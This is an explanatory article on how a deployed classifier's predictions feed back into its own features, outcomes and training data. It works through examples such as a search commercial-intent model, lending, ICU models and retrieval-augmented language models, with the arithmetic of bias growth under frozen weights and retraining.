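# How a deployed classifier's predictions change the data it is later updated on

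## How can a classifier change the data it is later updated on?

A classifier is a statistical model that gives each item (such as an email, a loan applicant or a search query) a score for belonging to a category. Companies and public agencies act on these scores, and their actions can change the measurements and records used to compute the classifier's next scores. Engineers call this a feedback loop. It can make a classifier steadily less accurate even when every measurement is correct, and the people who maintain the classifier may not know the loop exists.

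The score comes from features, the measured inputs, each multiplied by a weight. To set the weights, the builders collect examples for which they already have the right answer, called a label, and choose the weights that best reproduce those answers. In logistic regression, a common method, the score for item $i$ is a probability between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{Y}_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 x_{i1} + \dots + w_k x_{ik})}}$$

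Here the $x$'s are the item's features and the $w$'s are the weights. Many users want a yes or no answer, so they choose a threshold, say 0.7, and treat every item that scores above it as a member of the category.

The owners of a deployed classifier can update it in two ways. In a feature refresh, they collect new values of the $x$'s and compute new scores with the old $w$'s. In retraining, they fit the $w$'s again on newer examples with newer labels. A frozen model is one whose owners refresh its features but don't change its weights. One reason to freeze a model is that labels can be expensive, since retraining may need people to judge new examples by hand, while a refresh needs only new measurements.

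### A classifier of commercial intent

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a classifier that predicts whether a search query has commercial intent, meaning roughly that the person typing it is looking to buy something. The example is hypothetical, but its elements are ordinary parts of a search company's advertising business.

The builders make the classifier for offline work, to break their data down by type of query and forecast how query volumes will grow. Nothing a searcher sees depends on the scores. One feature they choose is expected click cost, the average price an advertiser pays when somebody clicks on an ad for that query. This is a sensible choice because advertisers have reason to pay more to reach people who are ready to spend. Expected click cost is itself the output of another model, which estimates it from the country,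 the topic of the query and the particular keyword. The builders periodically refresh the features with data from a recent window of time, but they rarely or never retrain the classifier, because retraining requires hand-labelled queries and a statistician's attention.

Then the engineers who run the ad-serving system learn about the classifier. Their system answers a query by fetching candidate ads, which compete in an auction for places on the results page. Fetching more candidates is more worthwhile when the searcher is likely to buy, so the engineers use the classifier's score to decide how many to fetch. Chamandy and colleagues consider two rules the engineers might adopt. One fetches extra candidates whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The other makes the number of candidates proportional to the odds, $\hat{Y}/(1-\hat{Y})$, which rise steeply near the top of the scale. Raising the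 score from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the odds from 4 to 9, which more than doubles the number of candidates.

When a query has a high score, the serving system fetches more candidate ads for it, more advertisers bid for the same places, and the average price of a click goes up. At the next refresh, the builders collect that price as the query's new click cost, and the old weights turn it into a higher score. Under the odds rule, the higher score brings in still more ads, and the cycle can repeat at every refresh. The size of the effect depends on how strongly scores affect prices and prices affect scores. Under the threshold rule, every query above the threshold gets the same extra fetching. The queries most at risk are those close to the threshold, because a chance rise in click cost can push a query above it and the added competition in the auction can then keep it there.

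All of this can happen even when the classifier was right to score the query as commercial, in which case it ends up overconfident. If an error had inflated the original score, the error grows.

The same thing happens in reverse to a query with a mistakenly low score. For example, many people might type "boiler losing pressure" because they need a repair engineer. If the query scores low, the serving system fetches few ads, so few advertisers compete and clicks stay cheap. The next refresh then includes a low click cost, which seems to confirm the mistaken score. A person labelling queries by hand might well spot the problem, but labels are used only at retraining.

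The same people still type the same words for the same reasons. Only the price of a click, which the builders used as a stand-in for intent, has changed. Before the ads team started using the classifier's score, the price reflected what advertisers thought the query was worth. Now it also reflects the classifier's own earlier score, while the weights still encode the old relation between price and intent. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, treat this as normal, because builders usually tune a model on data it has not yet influenced, so most deployed models cannot account for their own effect on their surroundings.

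### Three routes back into the data

Predictions can change a feature, as in the search example. They can also change the outcome the classifier is meant to predict, or determine which outcomes are recorded.

Wager and colleagues give a second example of a moving feature, which they call a caricature. A search engine uses a classifier to score how "newsy" each result is. In the historical data, people click more often on newsy results, so the classifier gives weight to the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. The search engine then features high-scoring results more prominently, which brings them more clicks and raises their scores, even though the web pages have not changed.

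A prediction can change the outcome itself. In a bank loan example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments help cause the default. The bank correctly records that the borrower failed to repay, but its records don't show that the same borrower might have repaid a cheaper loan.

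A prediction can determine which outcomes enter the data without changing the features or the outcomes themselves. An employer who uses a model's predictions to decide whom to hire learns how well the hired candidates work, but learns nothing about the rest. If a rejected candidate would have excelled, the data contains no label that could be used to correct the model. Similarly, police departments record crime mainly where officers patrol.

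Which of these changes matter depends on how the owners update the model. If its weights are frozen, only changes that reach the features can alter an item's later scores. Altered or missing outcomes cause problems when the owners retrain the model or test it against the records. Altered outcomes can also affect a frozen model if it takes past outcomes as inputs. For example, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, and a lending model that uses credit scores will pick up the change at the next data refresh, without retraining.

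Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, draw finer distinctions by describing automated decision-making as a chain. A person enters from the wider population with certain real characteristics, which the features and the eventual outcome measure imperfectly. A model turns the features into a prediction, and a rule turns the prediction into a decision. The decision can affect any link except the computation of the prediction itself, which gives five kinds of loop. They checked the scheme against 24 papers on fairness in automated decisions and found that it covered them. The last column below matches their loops to the three routes.

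| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | The measured inputs | Time spent viewing an item depends on what the platform recommended | Moves a feature |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news articles shift a reader's political opinions | Changes the outcome, and usually features too |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | Changes the outcome |
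| ML model | Which examples enter the training or test data | A lender sees repayment only from people who received loans | Decides which outcomes count |
| Sampling | Who turns up to receive a score | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Decides which outcomes count |

The individual loop spans two routes and is hard to distinguish from the feature loop in practice. If a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will respond by learning more and others by drilling for the entrance test, and both groups will get better scores. Pagan and colleagues call such loops adversarial because people react strategically to the rule, and they note that much of the literature assumes real qualifications have changed when only the measured features have. The viewing-time example is clearer, because how long somebody looks at an item depends on whether the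 platform offered it, even if the offer did not change the viewer's tastes.

Several loops can also run at once. Lending decisions can create all five by affecting a borrower's finances, credit score and repayment, the records available for training, and the pool of applicants.

A feedback loop does not always make a classifier worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system for two groups of users who were equally interested in an item, with a measurement error that understated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The recommendations fed back into the feature, and over 50,000 time steps the understatement almost disappeared, because the simulation adds new and accurate information about what users like in every round. In the search story, by contrast, the new click costs reflect both the ads team's intervention and whatever information they still contain about searchers,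 and the refresh cannot separate the two.

### Self-fulfilling and self-negating loops

Predictions are self-fulfilling when they make the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating when they make it less likely. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) introduced the first idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with the parable of a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour of its insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote, he calls the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true.

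The machine-learning usage of "self-fulfilling prophecy" is looser than Merton's in two respects. First, his prophecy is false at the outset, whereas a classifier's loop can start from a correct score. Under the definition in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024), the prediction sets off the loop whether or not it matches the true label. Second, Merton's bank really does fail, whereas the query in the search story never becomes more commercial, so the prophecy comes true only in the click cost and the score. Some writers speak instead of positive and negative feedback, but those terms are ambiguous, since engineers use "positive" for a loop that amplifies and other people use it for a loop whose results they like.

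*Production ML systems*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives everyday examples of self-reinforcing and self-negating loops. A university ranking that rewards selectivity draws more applicants to the top schools. If those schools admit the same number of students as before, they become more selective and rise further. A forecast of traffic near a beach creates a self-negating loop when it uses the size of the beach crowd as a feature. A forecast of heavy traffic keeps people at home, the smaller crowd leads to a lighter forecast, and the lighter forecast brings people back, so the loop may not settle down.

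The same page lists models that are not in a loop. One forecasts a mayoral election from a survey of voters, but the forecast is published only after the polls close, so it can't influence the vote. Another predicts house prices from floor area, number of bedrooms and location, which an owner can't quickly change in response to a forecast. The house-price argument covers only the features. If buyers and sellers look at the predicted price while they bargain, the forecast could still change the sale price, which is the label the model would be retrained on.

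### Drift with outside causes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to any classifier. For example, click costs would rise during a holiday season or when a new competitor starts bidding. Drift is any change over time in the data, or in the relation between features and labels, whatever the cause. Gower-Winter and colleagues divide it into intrinsic drift, which comes from outside, and performative drift, which the model's own predictions cause, and they note that both can occur in one system at the same time. Ordinary drift detectors raise an alarm when the data change but cannot distinguish between the two types.

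A rise in click costs can call for opposite responses from the owner of the commercial-intent classifier, depending on its cause. The score should rise too if advertisers have noticed that a query now attracts buyers. But if costs rose because the ads team acted on last month's score, the increase provides no new information about searchers and should be discounted. The click-cost column doesn't distinguish between these causes.

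### Why builders often do not know who uses their scores

If a builder knew every path by which a classifier's score affects its features, they could study each one directly. Wager and colleagues describe the obvious method, which is to switch off the rules that the score triggers in a small experiment and compare the results with and without them. They add that this is impossible in a large industrial system where many classifiers feed into one another, because nobody can list all the paths in advance.

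Part of the reason is organisational. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes "undeclared consumers", which are systems that use a model's predictions without the knowledge of the team that runs it. If a team makes its model's predictions widely available, either live or in files and logs, and doesn't control access, other teams can feed them into their own systems without saying so. They do this without bad faith, because a ready-made score is convenient for engineers with a deadline. The original team then cannot foresee what a change to its model will break elsewhere, or tell whether another system is altering its model's inputs.

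Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the outside world. One system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. An improvement to either changes what visitors click on, and therefore the data for both systems. The two systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model can change how that firm trades, which moves the prices that a rival's model takes as input.

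It is unclear how common these problems are. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and cites six of them on undeclared consumers and nine on hidden feedback loops, but those counts measure what researchers write about, not how often companies have these problems. Its example of an undeclared consumer is a marketing team that reuses a sentiment model built to sort customer-support messages, without telling the model's owners. When the owners change how the model splits text into units, the marketing reports go wrong. This dependency would become a feedback loop if the marketing team used the model's scores to target campaigns, and those campaigns changed what customers wrote to support.

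Sculley and colleagues observe that feedback loops are harder to detect when they build up gradually, as they may when owners update a model infrequently. In the commercial-intent example, months could pass between the day the ads team starts using the score and the first model update that reflects the effect, and by then the model's builders would have little reason to connect the two.

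## How does the error grow when inputs are refreshed but the model is not retrained?

Once the ads team acts on the commercial-intent scores, every refresh brings in click costs that the previous scores helped to set. Chamandy and colleagues are right to say only that the effect "can worsen in successive time periods", because the error does not always grow at every refresh. In many loops it grows for a few refreshes and then stops. In others it grows without limit, or it moves an item across a threshold and keeps it there. The result depends on how strongly a score changes the feature, how long the feature keeps the effect of older scores, and whether the ads team acts on a threshold.

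### Feedback as a gap between two predictions

The arithmetic is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $\hat{Y}/(1-\hat{Y})$. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, and 27% has log-odds of −1. Logistic regression adds up the weighted features to get the log-odds and then converts them to a probability, so the classifier is linear in log-odds. Below, $\hat{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the log-odds that the classifier gives item $i$ at refresh $t$.

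Chamandy and colleagues, following Wager and colleagues, define feedback as the difference between two predictions for the same item at the same time. One is the prediction the classifier makes after its owners have published the previous one. The other is the feedback-free prediction, which the same classifier would have made if nobody had ever seen its scores:

$$\text{feedback}_i^{\,t+1} = \hat{y}_i^{\,t+1} - \hat{y}_i^{\,t+1}[\varnothing]$$

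The symbol $[\varnothing]$ marks the feedback-free version of a quantity. If a query scores 1.3 today and would have scored 1.0 had the ads team never used the classifier's scores, the feedback is 0.3. Nobody can observe both numbers, because the ads team either used the scores or didn't.

Feedback, as defined here, is how far publication moved the prediction, not how far the prediction is from the true answer. It equals the classifier's error only if the feedback-free prediction was correct. If that prediction was too low, some upward feedback would bring the score closer to the truth. Below, "bias" means the gap from the feedback-free prediction.

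The definition doesn't limit how feedback behaves, so both papers add two assumptions. The first is one-period memory, which means that once you know an item's latest prediction, its earlier ones give no further information about the feedback. This would fail if advertisers who raised their bids in response to competition in March were still bidding high in June. The second is additivity, which means that a given published score shifts the next prediction by the same amount whatever the feedback-free prediction is. This would fail if fetching more candidate ads raised the price only for queries that many advertisers wanted. Wager and colleagues suggest a similar exception for search results, where promotion may affect good results differently from terrible ones.

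Under both assumptions, the average feedback depends only on the last published prediction. The feedback function $f$ describes this dependence:

$$\hat{y}_i^{\,t+1} = \hat{y}_i^{\,t+1}[\varnothing] + f(\hat{y}_i^{\,t})$$

Old predictions can have a lasting influence even with one-period memory. March's score affects May's, but only through April's.

### From score to price and back

Suppose click cost $x$ is the classifier's only feature, with weight $w$ and a constant $w_0$, so that $\hat{y} = w_0 + wx$. Suppose also that each unit of published log-odds adds $\gamma$ dollars to the next average click cost. The new price is then $x^{t+1}[\varnothing] + \gamma\hat{y}^{\,t}$, where $x^{t+1}[\varnothing]$ is what the price would have been without the classifier's influence. Putting this price into the classifier gives

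$$\hat{y}^{\,t+1} = w_0 + w\,x^{t+1}[\varnothing] + w\gamma\,\hat{y}^{\,t} = \hat{y}^{\,t+1}[\varnothing] + \theta\,\hat{y}^{\,t}, \qquad \theta = w\gamma$$

The next prediction is the next feedback-free prediction plus $\theta$ times the current prediction. The feedback slope $\theta$ is the feature's weight multiplied by its response to the score. For example, if an extra dollar of click cost adds 0.6 to the log-odds, and an extra unit of log-odds adds 50 cents to the click cost, then $\theta$ is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. These numbers and those in the worked examples below are invented.

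With several features, $\theta$ is the sum of each feature's weight times its response, so the loops through different features can reinforce or offset one another. For example, extra ads might raise the click cost but lower the share of people who click on each ad. Because $w$ is fixed in a frozen model, $\theta$ changes only when $\gamma$ does. The ads team can change $\gamma$ by editing its own code.

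Chamandy and colleagues think feedback is rather unlikely to be exactly linear in practice, but they use the linear form because it is easy to analyse. It is still a useful starting point because most smooth responses are close to a straight line over a small range of scores.

### A constant baseline

Suppose a query would always score 1 without feedback, and $\theta$ is 0.3. The classifier's constant is −2, so a click cost of $5 gives log-odds of −2 + 0.6 × 5 = 1. After the ads team begins to use the score, the refreshes go as follows.

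| Refresh | Click cost | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | $5.00 | 1.00 | 73.1% |
| 1 | $5.50 | 1.30 | 78.6% |
| 2 | $5.65 | 1.39 | 80.1% |
| 3 | $5.70 | 1.417 | 80.5% |
| Limit | $5.71 | 1.43 | 80.7% |

The score rises at every refresh, but by less each time: 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027. Each rise is only 0.3 times the one before, so the total approaches a limit. For a baseline $b$ the limit is

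$$b\,(1 + \theta + \theta^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-\theta}$$

which is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in this example. At the limit the bias is 0.43, exactly what a published score of 1.43 produces at the next refresh (0.3 × 1.43), so the score stops moving.

The score of a query with a baseline of −1 moves in the opposite direction. The ads team fetches fewer ads for the query, its price falls, and its log-odds settle at −1.43, which lowers its probability from 27% to 19%. Linear feedback with a positive slope therefore pushes scores away from 50% in both directions and makes the classifier's predictions more confident than the evidence justifies.

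The limit exists only if $\theta$ is below 1. At $\theta$ = 1 the log-odds go 1, 2, 3, 4 and keep rising by one each time. At $\theta$ = 1.2 they go 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and every rise is larger than the last. This growth is easy to miss on a chart of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Log-odds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the curve appears to level off.

If a higher score lowers the next one, $\theta$ is negative. When $\theta$ is −0.3, the log-odds go 1, 0.7, 0.79, 0.763, with smaller and smaller swings around a limit of 1/1.3, or about 0.77. At −1 they alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and below −1 the swings grow.

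*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) solves the same kind of equation for a user's interest in an item that a recommender system keeps showing. It finds the same boundaries: the sequence settles when the multiplier on the current value is between −1 and 1, alternates at −1, and grows exponentially above 1, unless it starts exactly at its resting point. In a system updated in steps, like this one, a linear loop with a slope of 0.3 has positive feedback and still settles. Pagan and colleagues' statement that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is therefore too strong for such a system.

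Even when the bias has a limit, it can take many refreshes to get close to it. At $\theta$ = 0.3, the query reaches nine tenths of its eventual bias by the second refresh. At $\theta$ = 0.9, the limit is ten times the baseline, and the bias takes 22 refreshes to cover nine tenths of the distance. An owner who refreshes weekly would see the bias rise for five months and could easily conclude that it will grow without limit. The size of each rise is a better guide than the score itself. The first three rises shrink at $\theta$ = 0.9 (0.90, 0.81 and 0.73) and grow at $\theta$ = 1.05 (1.05, 1.10 and 1.16).

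The effect of an error also depends on whether it is repeated. If a glitch in the data inflates a score by 1 at a single refresh, and the slope $\theta$ is 0.3, the glitch adds 0.3 to the next score, 0.09 to the one after, and soon almost nothing. But if the classifier overrates a query because its weights are wrong for that sort of query, the same error enters at every refresh and the loop multiplies it by $1/(1-\theta)$, or 1.43. If an error in the original score keeps growing in a loop with a slope below 1, something is renewing it at each refresh.

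### A growing baseline

The feedback-free prediction can also change over time. Suppose it grows by 10% per period and $\theta$ is again 0.3. Constant percentage growth is more natural for a model that predicts an amount, such as spending, than for one that predicts a probability, but the recursion is the same.

| Period | Feedback-free prediction | Actual prediction | Bias | Bias relative to feedback-free prediction |
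|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 0.49 | 37% |
| 4 | 1.46 | 2.01 | 0.55 | 37% |

The bias goes on growing for as long as the baseline does, but the relative bias levels off at 37.5%. To see why, let $g$ be the growth factor (1.1 here) and suppose that the actual prediction has settled at $c$ times the feedback-free one. Dividing the recursion by the new feedback-free prediction gives $c = 1 + \theta c/g$. Solving for $c$ and subtracting 1 gives

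$$\text{relative bias} = \frac{\theta}{g-\theta}$$

The formula holds for positive slopes below $g$. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with variables that also grew, and the relative error of the uncorrected predictions levelled off in the same way.

Growth in the baseline reduces the relative bias, because each round of feedback starts from a prediction made when the baseline was smaller. With $\theta$ at 0.3, the relative bias reaches 43% if the baseline is flat and 50% if it shrinks by 10% per period. If the baseline shrinks faster than the feedback dies away, the relative bias grows without limit. For example, with $\theta$ at 0.95 and a baseline that shrinks by 10% per period, the prediction falls by only about 5% per period in the long run. The prediction and the baseline both approach zero, but the prediction becomes an ever larger multiple of what it should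 be.

### Features that keep their past shifts

In the examples so far, click cost returns to its outside level at each refresh, and the latest score then adds to it. Some features don't reset, such as a product's total review count, which includes every review that earlier recommendations brought in. Even a price can carry over earlier effects if advertisers start their next bids from last month's price.

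If the feature keeps every past shift and nothing else changes, each new score adds to the old score instead of to the baseline:

$$\hat{y}^{\,t+1} = \hat{y}^{\,t} + \theta\,\hat{y}^{\,t} = (1+\theta)\,\hat{y}^{\,t}$$

Now any positive slope makes the score grow without limit. A $\theta$ of 0.05 raises the score by 5% a week, so after 52 weeks it is about 12.6 times its starting value. In a feature that resets, the same slope would permanently bias the score by only 5.3%.

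Most real features are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the feature keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its accumulated shift from one refresh to the next. With a constant baseline, the bias then settles at $\theta/(1-\rho-\theta)$ times the baseline, provided $\rho + \theta$ is below 1. For a slope of 0.05 the results are:

| Fraction of past shift kept | Eventual bias |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
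| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 100% |
| 0.95 or more | No limit |

With positive feedback, the growth depends on the sum of everything that one unit of prediction contributes directly to later predictions. If the first contribution is 0.05 and the feature keeps nine tenths of its shift at each refresh, the contributions are 0.05, 0.045, 0.0405 and so on, which add up to 0.5. That total doubles the baseline, as a one-period slope of 0.5 would. If the total reaches 1, predictions grow without limit. An owner who measures only the effect on the next refresh can therefore miss a runaway loop, because an effect of 0.05 is enough to cause one if the feature keeps 95% of its shift.

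A delay has a milder effect. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) describes a population split into groups that learn about a new classifier at different speeds. The fastest group responds to the current version while slower groups are still responding to older ones, so the data can keep shifting for several rounds after the institution stops changing its model. In the search example, large advertisers with automated bidding might react within a day and small firms within a month. If each score has its whole effect of 0.3 four refreshes later instead of at the next one, the query still ends at 1.43 but takes about four times as long to get there.

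Brown and colleagues also give a general condition under which the data settle when a classifier's owners keep redeploying it unchanged. In their model, the next distribution of the data depends on the current distribution and the deployed classifier. If each round brings any two starting distributions closer together by at least some fixed proportion, the data converge to the same distribution wherever they started. Without this condition, the data may alternate forever between two distributions, a behavior they call "thrashing". For a linear loop with one-period memory, the condition amounts to a slope $\theta$ between −1 and 1, since two scores that differ by 1 before a refresh differ by $\theta$ after it.

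Memory can be modelled as a weighted average, in which part of the population responds to the latest classifier and the influence of older ones fades geometrically. But real memory may not follow this pattern. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of music platforms, where listeners' behaviour depends on the entire history of recommendation models, and makes no assumptions about the form of that dependence.

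Long memory can also make the effect of an item's history permanent. In a loop with a slope of 0.3 and no memory beyond one period, two queries with the same baseline end up with the same score even if one starts higher by accident. When the feature keeps every past shift, the gap between them grows by the factor $1+\theta$ at each refresh. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI*, treat this kind of dependence as a fairness problem, because they want each person's long-run average result to be independent of where that person started. Citing earlier work in control theory, they warn that feedback which responds to an accumulated total can destroy this independence, even in systems that look harmless. The AI system in their model is retrained, so their warning is about accumulated feedback in general, not frozen models in particular.

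### Thresholds and lock-in

A threshold can make a temporary disturbance permanent even when the feature has no long memory. Suppose the ads team fetches extra candidates whenever a query's log-odds are above 0, and this raises click cost, which adds 0.5 to the next score. This rule resembles those in a pilot study by Wager and colleagues, who raised certain features whenever the log-odds were positive, which created a jump in the feedback function at zero.

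A query with a baseline score of −0.3 is below the threshold of 0, so the ads team does nothing and the score stays at −0.3. Then a brief burst of advertising by one company adds 0.4 for a single period, which lifts the score to +0.1, and the ads team's rule applies. By the next refresh the burst is over, but the rule has added 0.5 to the baseline, so the score is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. The rule therefore applies again, and the score stays at +0.2. The query's probability has risen from 43% to 55%, although nothing about the searchers has changed.

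In this example the loop never adds more than 0.5, so the bias does not grow without limit. However, a temporary shock can lock in a positive label for any query with a baseline above −0.5 and no higher than 0 (probabilities between 38% and 50%). A query with a lower baseline becomes negative again after the shock because the extra 0.5 isn't enough to keep it positive, and one with a higher baseline would be positive anyway. Two queries in this range with the same searchers and the same baseline can therefore have different labels for years because only one of them happened to get a positive shock one month.

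The lock holds only until a large enough shock comes in the other direction. Suppose each refresh also adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The query with a baseline of −0.3 crosses the threshold only when the noise raises it by more than three standard deviations, which happens about once in 740 refreshes. It then takes a fall of two standard deviations to bring it back, which happens after about 44 refreshes on average, or most of a year if refreshes are weekly. A query with a baseline of −0.2 has the reverse odds and spends about 94% of its time above the threshold. Queries go from being mostly below the threshold to mostly above it at a baseline of −0.25, halfway across the band. Over a long enough period, the ads team's 50% cut-off therefore acts more like a 44% cut-off.

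If crossing the threshold lowers the next score, the item's prediction flips back and forth instead. For example, if the baseline log-odds are 0.2 and each positive score lowers the next one by 0.5, the log-odds go 0.2, −0.3, 0.2, −0.3. This is a one-item version of the thrashing that Brown and colleagues describe.

A threshold does more damage when the quantity it affects also keeps its past changes. Jiang and colleagues consider a user whose interest in an item rises whenever it is above some threshold and falls whenever it is below. They prove that the interest ends at one extreme or the other if its changes add up without limit and, from some point on, the threshold moves no faster than the interest does. The extreme it reaches depends on which side of the threshold the interest is on at that point.

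Pagan and colleagues found a similar split in a simulation where each recommendation moved a user's interest partway towards the recommended content. Users who began above the midpoint of the scale became more interested, and those who began below it became less interested. They retrained their recommender after every round, so the simulation does not directly test a frozen model. But the split results from a threshold combined with lasting changes in the users, and both can occur without retraining.

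### When the slope depends on the score

The ads team's other possible rule is to make the number of candidates proportional to the odds. This rule has no jump, but its response gets steeper as the score rises. Suppose each unit of odds adds 0.1 to the next log-odds. A query with a baseline log-odds of 1, or a probability of 73%, has odds of 2.7, so the first refresh adds about 0.27 to its log-odds. The log-odds eventually settle near 1.41, or a probability of 80%.

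For a query with a baseline of 1.5, or 82%, the log-odds instead go 1.5, 1.95, 2.20, 2.40, 2.61, 2.86, 3.24, 4.05, 7.2. The increases shrink for the first few refreshes, as they would in a loop with a limit, and then grow rapidly. With these numbers, the same classifier and rule cause a modest, bounded bias for queries with a baseline below about 79% and a runaway bias for queries above it. An average over all queries would describe neither group well.

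A real click price could not keep rising as it does in the second query. Each additional candidate ad probably raises the price by less than the one before, and advertisers won't pay more for a click than they expect to earn from it. Pagan and colleagues make the general point that saturation, where a response flattens out at high values, can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without limit. In that case the score stops rising because the price has reached a ceiling, but the score can still be badly wrong.

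Jiang and colleagues quote a standard condition for curved responses, similar to the one for redeployed classifiers. If a refresh always brings any two scores closer together by some minimum proportion, there is exactly one resting point and every starting score leads to it. A threshold rule violates this condition because scores of −0.01 and +0.01 can end up half a unit apart. Jiang and colleagues add that the condition is almost impossible to verify in practice, since nobody knows the true response function.

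### Language models that read their own output

A language model with a search tool goes through something similar to a feature refresh. It answers questions from web pages it retrieves, and people use its answers to write new web pages. The model's weights stay fixed while its inputs contain more and more of its earlier output.

Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this loop in *RAG Collapse*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. In one set-up, they asked a model the same question ten times with real web pages as references, turned one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the references with that article, and repeated the procedure. When they asked GPT-5.2 for the best current streamers on Twitch, some streamers appeared in only two of the first ten answers. After five rounds, every streamer appeared in either all ten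 answers or none. One who had originally appeared in half the answers was now in all of them, while another who had been mentioned often had disappeared.

Across three set-ups and 1,019 questions, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in a control where Druck and Smith added none of the model's own articles. They also ran the Twitch question nine times from the start, and the model settled on different streamers in different runs. Chance differences in the early rounds determined which answer became permanent, an effect called lock-in.

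A single model-written article could be enough to start the collapse, because the models cited their own articles more often than the original references, even when Druck and Smith controlled for quality. This bias strengthens the loop, much as a larger $\theta$ does in a classifier. But the simulations probably overstate the speed of any collapse on the real web. Two of the three set-ups assume that the search tool always finds the model's own articles, and none adds new human-written pages to compete with them. Druck and Smith left out new human writing because including it would have required too many further assumptions.

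### Why a frozen model cannot correct for the loop

The frozen weights still encode the old relation between click cost and intent. When the builders set them, a query's clicks cost $5.71 because its searchers were worth that much to advertisers, and log-odds of 1.43 were right. Now the extra competition can raise the click cost of a query worth only $5 to the same price, and the classifier gives both queries the same score.

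In the constant-baseline example, once the loop has settled, each price equals its outside level plus 50 cents per unit of log-odds. To undo that shift for every query, the weight on observed click cost should fall from 0.6 to 0.42 log-odds per dollar, and the constant should rise from −2 to −1.4. A classifier with these values would give the $5.71 query its feedback-free score of 1. The frozen model keeps multiplying the price by 0.6, however often its owners collect new data.

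More data doesn't help either. If the builders average click costs over ten times as many auctions, they get a more precise measurement of a price that already includes the effect of the ads team's rule. Comparing each month's scores with the previous month's can be falsely reassuring, because the scores agree almost perfectly once the loop has settled.

Fybish and Susnjak describe earlier work in which such a feedback loop eventually causes concept drift, a change in the relation between features and labels. Only new labels would reveal this change, and the owners of a model that isn't retrained have put off using them.

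The weights can also become outdated because outcomes change. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. Its model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, gives a 9% chance to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital excludes such patients. ECMO technology then improves, and some of them might now survive with it. But the model's weights still reflect the older machines, so it keeps giving similar patients 9%. Because the hospital no longer treats them with ECMO, its own records provide no evidence that this estimate is too low.

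## What happens when the model is retrained on data it has influenced?

Retraining can correct the errors of a model in a feedback loop if the new labels come from outside the loop, but if the model's own predictions helped produce the labels, the retrained model can learn the same errors.

For the commercial-intent classifier, the builders could get outside labels by asking people to read a fresh sample of queries and judge what each searcher wants. These judgements don't depend on click costs, or on the classifier's scores if the judges haven't seen them. A model fitted to the judgements and current prices would learn the same corrected weights as in the constant-baseline example, and the query the loop had raised from 1 to 1.43 would score 1 again. The ads team would then fetch fewer ads for that query, its price would fall, and its score would drift down to about 0.89. One round of retraining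 would replace an error of 0.43 with an error of 0.11 in the other direction.

The builders might instead save money by using clicks as labels, counting a query as commercial if enough searchers click on an ad. But the ads team has been fetching more candidates for high-scoring queries, so people who enter those queries see better ads. A query with a mistakenly high score could therefore get enough clicks to be labeled commercial, and the retrained model would repeat the mistake.

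### Retraining after outside drift

Retraining works well when the data have changed for reasons unrelated to the model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017. The model predicts hospital admission from what a nurse records when the patient arrives. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, which included the COVID-19 pandemic.

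Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient above a randomly chosen patient who was not admitted. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The original model averaged 0.875 over the six years, and versions retrained every three or six months averaged about 0.89. Retraining made more difference to the forecast of hospital beds needed, cutting the average daily error from 7.4 beds to between 4.0 and 4.5. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports a larger gap in AUC. An unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838.

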